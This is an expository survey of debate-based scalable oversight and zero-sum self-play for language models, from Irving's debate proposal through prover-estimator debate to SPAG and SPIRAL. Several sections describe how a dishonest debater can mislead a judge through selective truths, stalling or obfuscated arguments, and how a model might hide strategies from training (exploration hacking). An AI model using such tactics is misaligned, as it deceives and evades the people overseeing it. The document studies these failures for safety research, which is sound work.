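# Zero-Sum Self-Play for Language Models Without a Judge of Truth

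## Debate with a judge, and self-play without one

Self-play trains an AI system by having it compete against copies or earlier versions of itself. Nobody has to find the system an opponent, and the opponent improves as fast as the system does. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers its use in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced strategies stronger than those of human experts. In recent years researchers have also applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

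Self-play entered AI safety research separately. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two copies of a model argue before a human judge and be rewarded only for winning. They hoped that lies would lose such arguments, so that a model trying only to win would learn to tell the truth. Later training methods kept the two-sided contest but replaced the judge. Whether models trained this way would still learn to tell the truth is partly a question of game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose.

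### Zero-sum games and their equilibria

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the result of a match. One model can write the moves for both sides. The algorithm then makes the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely, and the adjusted model plays itself again.

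A game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. Each entry below is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the other player receives its negative.

| | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper | Opponent: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who notices will always play paper, which beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, so it averages ½ − ¼ = ¼ point per round. Paper is the best response to this strategy, meaning the reply with the highest average payoff. The strategy's exploitability is the average amount a best-responding opponent could win against it, here ¼ point per round. A player who mixes the three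 moves equally has an exploitability of zero, because every reply wins, loses and draws equally often.

If both players mix equally, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game where each side has finitely many moves to mix, the best result a player can guarantee against every opponent equals the lowest result to which a perfect opponent can hold that player. An equilibrium strategy therefore gives a player the best guarantee available against any opponent. This is why people who train by self-play care about equilibria. If training reaches one, they can work out from the payoffs alone what the model will have learned to do.

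Self-play may not converge. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has learned to beat an opponent's habitual rock will play paper, but the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock again. A model that trains only against its latest self can repeat this kind of cycle indefinitely. One common remedy is to keep a pool of older versions as opponents.

The definition of equilibrium applies to any kind of move, including sentences. When the moves are sentences, a statement is part of best play if no other statement would have scored better, so its truth matters only as far as it affects the score.

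### The debate game

Irving and colleagues began with a difficulty in supervising machines. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a simulated robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided, so somebody has to point them out. The alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, so somebody has to point that out too. If this continues, it becomes an argument between two parties who are both better informed than the person listening.

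1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements and decides who won. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing".
5. The reward is zero-sum: each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

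*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, so the judge never has to survey the whole tree. A debater who abandons the line, for example by suddenly proposing Hawaii, has conceded. If both debaters are strong, each has an incentive to steer towards the weakest point in the other's case, so the line they take is evidence about all the lines they did not take.

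Neither debater is told to lie. Both may argue for the same answer, and the hope is that at equilibrium they compete to tell the truth more convincingly. Both can also run on the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which keeps them equally strong. This is important because a much stronger debater might get away with lies that the weaker one cannot expose. Speaking first or last may still be an advantage, so Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as holding two debates with the speaking order reversed.

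Opposed rewards are hard to give up in debate because only a debater who gains from the other's defeat has a lasting incentive to expose a false story. Irving and colleagues concede that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. However, the contest can't be softened simply by rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, because nobody has a definition of honesty that could be written into the reward in advance. Two debaters with a shared interest could then agree on a consistent false story and both be rewarded.

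All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They leave it to experiment whether the claim holds in any particular setting. If it does, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that something like ordinary self-play can find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and that the resulting debaters are about as capable as systems trained without any safety measure. They worry about the second hope in particular. Two debaters might both become honest, lose the ability to expose lies through lack of practice, and then lose to a copy that drifts back into lying. Self-play could then cycle as it does in rock-paper-scissors, with honesty as one of the moves.

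Reasoning from the game's scoring to its equilibrium, and from there to the character of the trained model, can be called the honest-equilibrium argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) restate it in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a UK AI Security Institute paper co-written by Irving, as part of a structured argument that a particular system would be safe to deploy inside an AI company. They require a debate in which honesty is the equilibrium strategy for both sides, and evidence that training has come close to that equilibrium. They also assume that the human input rewards correct answers reliably enough, but they do not think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines.

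### Taking the judge away

Irving and colleagues had already described AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi by self-play, as the debate model with the "human judge replaced with rules of Go". AlphaZero's choice of the best move in a Go position means little to a weaker player. But if a second copy proposes a countermove, the first copy replies, and they continue to the end of the game, even a novice can see which side has the higher score.

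The comparison is apt, but it requires a truth-tracking judge, one whose verdict depends on whether the players' claims are true, at least often enough for true claims to win. The rules of Go act as such a judge here because the question under debate was which move is best in Go, and the score at the end of a well-played game is very good evidence on that question. The rules can't judge claims about anything other than Go.

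Later methods for language models kept two sides with roughly opposed rewards, played by copies or successive versions of one model. They changed the win signal, which sets the players' rewards. This was mostly to reduce human effort, since writing problems with known answers, grading outputs and collecting preferences are slow work. The stated aims were models that reason better or give answers people like more, so it would be unfair to judge these methods as if honesty had been promised.

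Four kinds of win signal have replaced the human judge. The first is the rules of a game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) has a single model play both sides of simple games and rewards it with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and *GameSmith* (2026) extends this approach to games composed by a language model. The second is a set of human-written answers. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) trains each new version of a model to tell these answers from its predecessor's. The third is learned preferences. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun et al., 2024), each player tries to maximise the probability that its response is the preferred one. The fourth is the score of a judge or audience that rewards whatever convinces it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), for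 example, language models grade answers without a correct answer to compare them with.

"Zero-sum" fits some of these games better than others. Wu and colleagues describe their game as constant-sum because the two players' probabilities of being preferred add up to one. Subtracting a half from each makes it zero-sum without changing any of the best moves. The term fits Chen and colleagues' game more loosely. The older version's role is to write answers that pass for human, and the newer version's role is to detect them, but the older version is already fixed when the newer one trains against it.

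Debate already relies on a human judge who lacks the correct answer, since otherwise there would be no need for the debate. The judge's verdict is supposed to match the truth because the other debater gains by finding a flaw and showing it. So for each of these games, one has to ask what connects the outcome to the truth. It may be the win signal itself, an opponent who can refute a falsehood before someone who will recognise the refutation, or nothing.

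### Winning, being correct, being honest

Winning, being correct and being honest are easy to confuse. Here, winning means only that a player received the higher reward. An answer is correct if it matches the facts, and a speaker is honest if what it says matches what it believes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the difference between correct and honest answers. They call an answer about a variable truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, which is what "correct" means here. They call it honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. One of their examples is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and must answer questions such as whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. If the readings make sunshine most likely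 but the sky was overcast, the answer "sunny" is honest but wrong. If the system instead answers "overcast" because it has learned that the person grading it expects clouds, it is correct but dishonest, and it also wins.

Honesty is easier to achieve than correctness in one respect. No system knows everything about its surroundings, so none can always be correct, but any system with beliefs can report its best guess. Honesty is harder to check, though, because a trainer can compare an answer with the facts when they are available but cannot simply look up what a model believes.

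To avoid the dispute over whether language models believe anything, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as what it answers when nothing in the conversation pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. Ren and colleagues can then ask the model about the same matter in a setting that rewards a falsehood, and compare the answers. Someone who believes that the US poverty rate was 11.4% in 2020 but writes for a client that it was under 5% has lied, whereas someone who sincerely believes the lower figure has made a mistake. They built the benchmark because many tests presented as measures of honesty check only factual accuracy, which a model can improve by knowing more.

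The debate literature does not always distinguish honesty from correctness either. In a small image-recognition experiment, Irving and colleagues call whichever player has to argue for the correct label "honest". This is reasonable when both players can see the image and so know what it shows. It is not reasonable when the debaters may be mistaken, because an honest debater can then lose a fair debate to a dishonest one who happens to be right.

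Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee honesty, even though a sufficiently knowledgeable system is correct whenever it is honest, as Friedl and colleagues explain. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code works from a human engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The model might learn to say whether the code works, or it might learn to say what the engineer would say. Both policies give the same answers throughout training and earn the same rewards. They differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, where a model with the second policy will say the code works even though its own best guess is that the code is broken. If this can happen when the feedback is perfect, a win signal with no link to correctness gives even less reason to expect honesty.

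The honest-equilibrium argument therefore has to show both that winning answers are correct and that correct answers are honest. The debate proposal also leaves a gap between training and use, because the opponent is present only during training. Irving and colleagues say that after training it is enough to stop once the answers have been given, which leaves the model with no opponent to refute it.

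If something other than a truth-tracking judge decides who wins, is honesty still the best strategy, and would self-play training produce a model that stays honest outside the game? If not, what could make honesty the best strategy again without someone who already knows the truth?

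## Why honesty is supposed to win a debate, and where the judge enters

Replacing the judge is harmless only if the argument for honesty never needed one. To find out, it helps to split the honest-equilibrium argument into its premises. Irving and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues do not list them in this form, but between them they rely on five:

1. The debaters' rewards are opposed, so neither gains by covering for the other.
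2. The verdict depends on the truth. If the facts were different, the judge would decide differently, at least often enough to matter.
3. A lie is cheaper to expose than to defend, so an honest debater about as able as the liar can find the flaw and show it to the judge.
4. Training brings the debaters close to the equilibrium of the game.
5. The model stays honest after training, when it may have no opponent.

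Opposed rewards, a truthful verdict and lies that are easy to expose are meant to make honesty the best strategy in the game. Concluding that the trained model will be honest also requires the premises about training and persistence, and Buhl and colleagues treat both as unsolved. Their main worry about training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. One check they suggest, which amounts to estimating a debater's exploitability, is to freeze that debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back.

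They do not assume that honesty lasts without supervision either. In their proposal, the debates continue while the company uses the system, and the developers keep retraining it on the results. They also restrict the system to work where a few errors could not do much damage.

### A mathematical model of debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, gave the game itself a mathematical form. They begin with a set of possible worlds, each of which is one complete way the facts could be. A debate then runs as follows:

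1. Chance picks a world w, and both debaters see w and the question.
2. Each debater chooses an answer without seeing the other's choice.
3. The debaters take turns making arguments. The finished dialogue, including the question and the answers, is t.
4. The judge carries out one experiment e, which depends on the dialogue, and learns its result e(w).
5. The first debater receives the payoff u₁(t, e(w)), a number between −1 and 1, and the second receives its negative.
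6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome of the debate.

The result e(w) is a set of worlds that includes the real one. If the question is which restaurant to visit, the experiment might be to compare two menus. The judge then knows that the real world is one with those menus, but not how the food tastes. An experiment takes less effort than finding out the truth, but may be less reliable.

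Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as part of the scoring rather than as a third player. The judge is a rule that selects the experiment and turns the dialogue and its result into payoffs. Since both debaters know w completely, an honest answer in this model is always correct, so the model leaves out debaters who are sincerely mistaken.

The error of a debate is the distance between its outcome and the true answer. For a yes-or-no question, the error can be 0 for a correct outcome and 1 for a wrong one. A debate is truth-promoting if, in every world that could occur, every Nash equilibrium leads only to outcomes with zero error. It is ε-truth-promoting if the error of those outcomes is never more than ε. The definition covers every equilibrium because a designer cannot choose which one training will find. A game with one honest equilibrium and one dishonest one is therefore not truth-promoting.

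### Feature debate

To get results, Kovařík and Carey study a simplified version called feature debate. A world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function f of those features, and the answers are numbers between 0 and 1 as well. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The judge begins with correct probabilities for the features, updates on whatever the debaters reveal, and ends with an estimate f̂ of the answer. The first debater's payoff is

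u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers. Each debater loses points for the distance between its own answer and the judge's final estimate, and gains points for the opponent's distance.

The judge can check one feature per debate, so lying about a feature is pointless. The opponent would point out the lie, and the judge would check that feature and punish the liar. Kovařík and Carey therefore allow only true statements about features. A dishonest debater can still mislead the judge by choosing which true things to reveal.

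If the question depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough to make the debate truth-promoting. Suppose two features matter and the debate lasts two rounds. Each debater speaks twice, so either can reveal both features whatever the other does, and the judge's estimate will then equal the truth. If the truth is 1, a debater who answers 1 against an opponent who answers 0.4 earns |1 − 0.4| − |1 − 1| = 0.6. Any false answer loses to the true one in the same way.

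The guarantee disappears when there are too few rounds. Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if all ten of its bolts are sound, and the judge starts by giving each bolt an independent 50% chance of being sound. In fact all ten are sound. The debater arguing that the bridge is safe needs to show all ten bolts to prove it, but can show only two in two rounds. The opponent can avoid revealing any others by talking about the colour of the paint. Eight bolts remain unknown, so the judge's estimate that the bridge is safe is (½)⁸, or 1 in 256. Both debaters do best by giving that number as their answer, although the true probability is 1.

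This is an instance of what Kovařík and Carey call an unfair question. They prove that when N + 1 features matter, a debate of N rounds, just one too few, can have an error as large as 1 in the worst world. For some other questions, the error averages ½ over all worlds. One example is whether the number of sound bolts is odd. As long as one bolt is unknown, odd and even remain equally likely, so the best answer is ½ whatever the facts are.

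A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a fact that looks fatal to the other side's case but has an equally improbable remedy. The honest debater then has to spend a round revealing the remedy. In harsher versions of the example, one such attack takes several rounds to answer.

Other questions are much easier to debate. If each fact is independent evidence for or against the answer, both debaters play their strongest facts, and the remaining error depends only on how unequal the two sides' remaining evidence is. Such a debate can come close to the truth well before the debaters have revealed everything. Kovařík and Carey also derive a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the true answer. If reversing the speaking order would change the judge's final estimate under best play, the worst-case error is at least half that change.

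Irving and colleagues had already tried a similar game with pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but sided with the honest debater on 88.9% when the debaters picked the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the six-pixel figure fell from 88.9% to 74.4%. The debaters were search programs that could consult the judge freely while planning their moves, so the results estimate what happens under nearly optimal play but don't show that training would find such play.

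### When the payoffs are the same in every world

In Kovařík and Carey's model, the facts can affect the payoffs in three ways. The judge can run an experiment whose result depends on the world. The judge may already know something about the case, for instance from having eaten at one of the two restaurants. Or the rules may limit the debaters to true messages, as with the pixels, so they cannot produce the same dialogue in every world.

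General knowledge helps the judge only if one of these routes is open. A judge who knows what an 8 looks like but has to take the debaters' word for every pixel learns nothing about the picture, because a liar can describe an 8 as easily as an honest debater can.

Now suppose all three routes are closed. The experiment always gives the same result, the judge has observed nothing about the case, and the debaters can say the same things whatever the facts are. The payoff is then u₁(t), which depends only on the dialogue. For example, if a coin has landed heads or tails, and both debaters have seen it but nobody else ever will, their possible answers, arguments and payoffs are the same either way, so they are playing the same game.

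If that game has finitely many strategies, it has an equilibrium. Suppose both debaters play this equilibrium in both worlds, ignoring the coin. A debater who deviates, even by using what it knows about the coin, still faces the same opponent in the same game, so it cannot do better. These strategies are therefore an equilibrium of the whole debate. They produce the same answers with the same probabilities in both worlds, but any answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so the debate is not truth-promoting. In this equilibrium, the debate is right no more often than always guessing the most likely answer would be. If the answers are numbers, the error in one of the two worlds is at least half the distance between the two true answers.

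Other equilibria may be honest, but they give debaters no advantage for being honest. If telling the truth were best play in both worlds, then "tails" would be best play when the coin shows tails and, since the game is the same in both worlds, also when it shows heads. A liar would do as well as an honest debater, so training would not favor honesty.

In practice, training is likely to teach the debaters to say whatever the judge happens to favour. Suppose the judge believes "heads" 60% of the time when the debaters disagree, and the winner gets 1 point and the loser −1. Saying "heads" against "tails" then earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, whichever way the coin landed. Two well-trained debaters will both say "heads" every time. Irving and colleagues similarly remark that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden.

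The derivation does not depend on how clever the judge is or how long the debate lasts. It also covers scoring rules that compare the players' reports with one another instead of asking a judge. Such a rule may have an honest equilibrium, but it will also have one in which the reports carry no information. Game theorists call messages cheap talk when they require no effort or resources to send and nobody can check them.

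Whether payoffs depend on the facts also varies with the question, since the rules of Go can settle only claims about Go. Even payoffs that depend on the facts may fail to favour the truth, as in the example of the ten bolts.

### Where the human sits in the later theorems

Later theorists have tried to demand as little of the judge as possible. They build on a result in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm and proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

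One of their examples is counting the primes up to a very large number x. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime, but without this check there would be no way to tell whether Bob's objections were honest.

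The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out a problem that can arise without it. Suppose Alice claims that x is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers below x into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that tells him x is not prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. In an obfuscated argument like this one, the premise that lies are easier to expose than to defend fails, even though the judge at the end is perfect.

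*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. In the simplest setting, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

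Human judgement enters their proofs as an oracle, which answers questions without showing how. Because people disagree, the proofs also cover the case where the oracle's answers vary at random. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice excludes a study because its method is flawed. She must state the probability that a person would agree the flaw exists, say ¾. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to ¾ of them agree with her. With random answers, the honest debater is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate raises that figure. The debate also needs more ratings if small shifts in human opinion could greatly change the result.

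The approach requires a written argument that people could check in full given enough time, and debaters that predict human judgements very accurately. The debate continues after training, but without people, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, keeps the branching argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks the subclaim up in turn. In the last round, the payoff depends on human judgement instead of Bob's probabilities. Alice earns points when Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she named.

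This makes obfuscation less effective. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains very little.

Bob can use the same method against a sound but delicate argument by casting slight doubt on each of its parts. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. The protocol rejects valid arguments that are not stable, which makes it less useful but does not cause it to accept false claims. The 2025 preprint defined stability in a way that broke its main theorem, and three of the coauthors found and repaired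 the error.

The theorem also assumes that Alice can answer every subquestion she raises. Under these conditions, she answers nearly all questions correctly in any approximate equilibrium where she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. Bob's workload includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per step, so ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced Bob's probabilities with random checks. Alice might argue that most papers in a field support some assumption by claiming that two thirds of them do. If the majority claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, his chance of finding a wrong one is then at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = ¼, which corresponds to ρ = 4. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99,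 a single wrong one could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it falls to 1 in 50. Bob wins immediately if Alice's argument is more sensitive than an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with suitable weights, and Alice has to break that one up as well. After d levels, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

Bob never has to know which subclaim is false, and the guarantee holds for every question, whereas the prover-estimator result holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also show that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. This is a stronger property than equilibrium, and they argue that it makes training more stable.

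But the advantage of honesty can be small. The protocol guarantees only that a false answer loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), this is 1 in 64, so a liar might win 63 debates out of 64 where an honest Alice would win them all. About 190 repetitions would catch the lie with 95% probability, still far fewer than the 970,299 subclaims at the bottom of a three-level argument with 99 parts at each step. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it can only ask for human judgements and can't examine how they are made.

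All of these protocols end with a human answer that the theorems take as correct. They define the true answer as what people would conclude if they judged every step. If people are systematically wrong about some kind of step, best play will reproduce their mistake. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can cope with an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out in training, but they count good human input among the hardest parts of their safety case.

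Replacing the final human answer with something unrelated to the question removes the only link between the payoffs and the facts. Alice's subclaims, Bob's probabilities and the sampling cannot restore that link, because they are all part of the dialogue or its rules.

### An attempt to train it

These theorems describe best play and leave open whether training leads to it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, tested this by training language models in prover-estimator debate. The debates used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words, and each began with the claim that one answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human, judging the last subclaim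 several times and taking a majority vote.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, and each iteration included three full debates per question. At every iteration, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probabilities and the oracle's verdicts. Every fifth iteration, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

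Neither model improved much. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to the original model's. With 3 and 8 billion parameters, the Brier scores still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 although it had access to the passage.

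Guan and Hou compare these results with the theory's assumptions: an estimator with accurate probabilities, arguments whose parts support the whole, players that respond well to each other, and a reliable oracle. They found none of these. Even the oracle's rewards were only weakly related to whether answers were correct. They conclude that the failure is structural, and that this kind of training may be unable to learn an equilibrium that exists in theory.

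The experiment is too weak to support the structural claim. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes, and they say their results do not refute the protocol. Their schedule gave a prover only about 20 updates in the 100-iteration run, so it is not surprising that the prover hardly changed. They also trained the estimator directly on the oracle's verdicts, whereas in the theorem its reward is the negative of the prover's. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem that the protocol exists to solve.

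The experiment does illustrate how weak the incentive to be honest can be. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/256, while the payoff in the last round alone can be anywhere from −1 to 1. A learning algorithm has to detect that small average despite the noise from an imperfect oracle and confused subclaims. So even with a judge that can read the passage, the premise that training reaches the equilibrium needs separate evidence, and Guan and Hou found none for prover-estimator debate.

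## Training on games whose rules decide the winner

Guan and Hou had to reward their debaters with verdicts that were only weakly related to the correct answers. A game with fixed rules avoids this problem because a program, the game engine, can work out who won. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on such games, though not mainly to produce strong players. Liu and colleagues contrast their work, SPIRAL, with systems built to win at Diplomacy or Werewolf. They describe competition as "a training scaffold to develop reasoning patterns" that the model can use on other tasks, such as mathematics.

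### Adversarial Taboo

An early attempt was SPAG. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on a word game called Adversarial Taboo:

1. The attacker receives a target word that the defender cannot see.
2. The two players talk in turns. The attacker may discuss anything related to the word but may not say it.
3. If the defender says the word without realising it, the attacker wins.
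4. The defender may announce a guess at any point. A correct guess wins the game and a wrong one loses it.
5. If neither has won after a fixed number of turns, the game is a draw.

Suppose the word is "conversation". The attacker might ask what people call an exchange like this one. A defender who answers the question loses, but one who suspects a trap can announce the word as a guess and win. A program can settle every game by searching the transcript for the word. This is partly why Cheng and colleagues chose the game, since games such as negotiation usually need a person or a trained model to decide the outcome.

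The models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, could not follow the rules reliably at first. Cheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 play itself on 30,000 words and trained the models to imitate the winner of each game. After that, each round of self-play had three steps:

1. They froze a copy of the current model and had it play both sides, one game for each word in a list drawn from the 50,000 most common English words.
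2. They kept the attacker's lines from games the attacker won and the defender's lines from games the defender won.
3. They trained the model on these lines, giving more weight to those that led to better results than expected. They also mixed in ordinary examples of following instructions, so that the model would not lose its general abilities.

Cheng and colleagues call this scheme offline, meaning the model learns from games the frozen copy has already played instead of playing new ones as it changes. They left out the losers' lines because learning from bad results made training unstable and damaged the model's general language skills.

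After three rounds, LLaMA-2-7B's average score on eight benchmarks had risen from 49.2 to 52.6. Imitating GPT-4 and then training on the instruction examples gave 51.2 without any self-play, so self-play itself added about 1.4 points. For Baichuan-2-13B, self-play added about one point, from 55.8 to 56.8, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ended slightly below where it had started.

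Cheng and colleagues also tried self-play on two word games without an adversary, 20 Questions and Guess My City. Both left LLaMA-2-7B slightly below its original score. They suggest that Guess My City covered too narrow a range of topics, so these results do not show that the lack of an adversary caused the drop.

### SPIRAL: one model in both seats

SPIRAL works online: the model plays new games after every update, so its opponent changes along with it. Liu and colleagues used three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, which is poker reduced to three cards and a single bet, and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources that they value differently. The training loop works as follows:

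1. The system picks one of the games at random and starts a match.
2. The model receives a text describing the game, its seat and the current position. It writes out some reasoning, followed by a move.
3. The game engine extracts the move and updates the position. The same model then receives a text written for the other seat.
4. When the game ends, the engine gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw. There are no rewards before the end.
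5. The algorithm updates the model on the turns of both seats, and the updated model plays the next batch.

Training lasted 400 updates with 128 samples each. For a model with four billion parameters, this took about 25 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

The updates use REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods. It adjusts the weights to make a response more likely if its score is positive and less likely if its score is negative, in proportion to the size of the score. All of a player's turns in a game get the same score, including the reasoning. A poor move in a game that the player won therefore becomes more likely, and only the results of many games can correct this.

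To reduce the noise, the algorithm does not use the result itself as the score. It uses the advantage, which is the difference between the result and a baseline, the result that was to be expected. Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline b for each game and each seat and update it after every game. They call this role-conditioned advantage estimation:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

Here R is the result for that seat, A is the advantage, and α is 0.95, so the baseline is a running average that changes slowly.

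Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games, loses 20% and draws 20%. Its average result is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. Subtracting these averages as baselines makes a win count as about +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. A draw counts as −0.4 for the first player but +0.4 for the second, because it is better than the second player's average result.

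A single baseline shared by both seats would have no effect, because the two results of a game always add up to zero and so their average is zero. On average, the algorithm would then strengthen whatever the model wrote in the first seat and weaken whatever it wrote in the second. These errors cancel out over enough games, but within one batch they can outweigh the effect of good moves.

When Liu and colleagues removed the role baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a move such as "bet", and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. One passage of the paper places the start of this collapse within 100 updates, and another places it after 200. The game engine still determined the winner correctly throughout. Because only winning is rewarded, the model keeps reasoning only as long as the updates reflect the benefit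 of reasoning.

### What the games taught

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games that Qwen3-32B, a larger model, played against itself. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
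|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on every model, but the large gains were all on base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in answering questions. The two models already trained to answer questions gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games.

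Some of the gain may come from learning to respond in the expected way. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than the 24.5% that random moves would win. After training on tic-tac-toe alone, its win rate in Pig Dice rose from 0.2% to 97.6%. An instruction-trained model that had not practised any games also won 97.6%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to reasoning habits that carry over from the games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the kinds of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These results fit their explanation, but a model improving at mathematics for another reason might also start splitting problems into cases.

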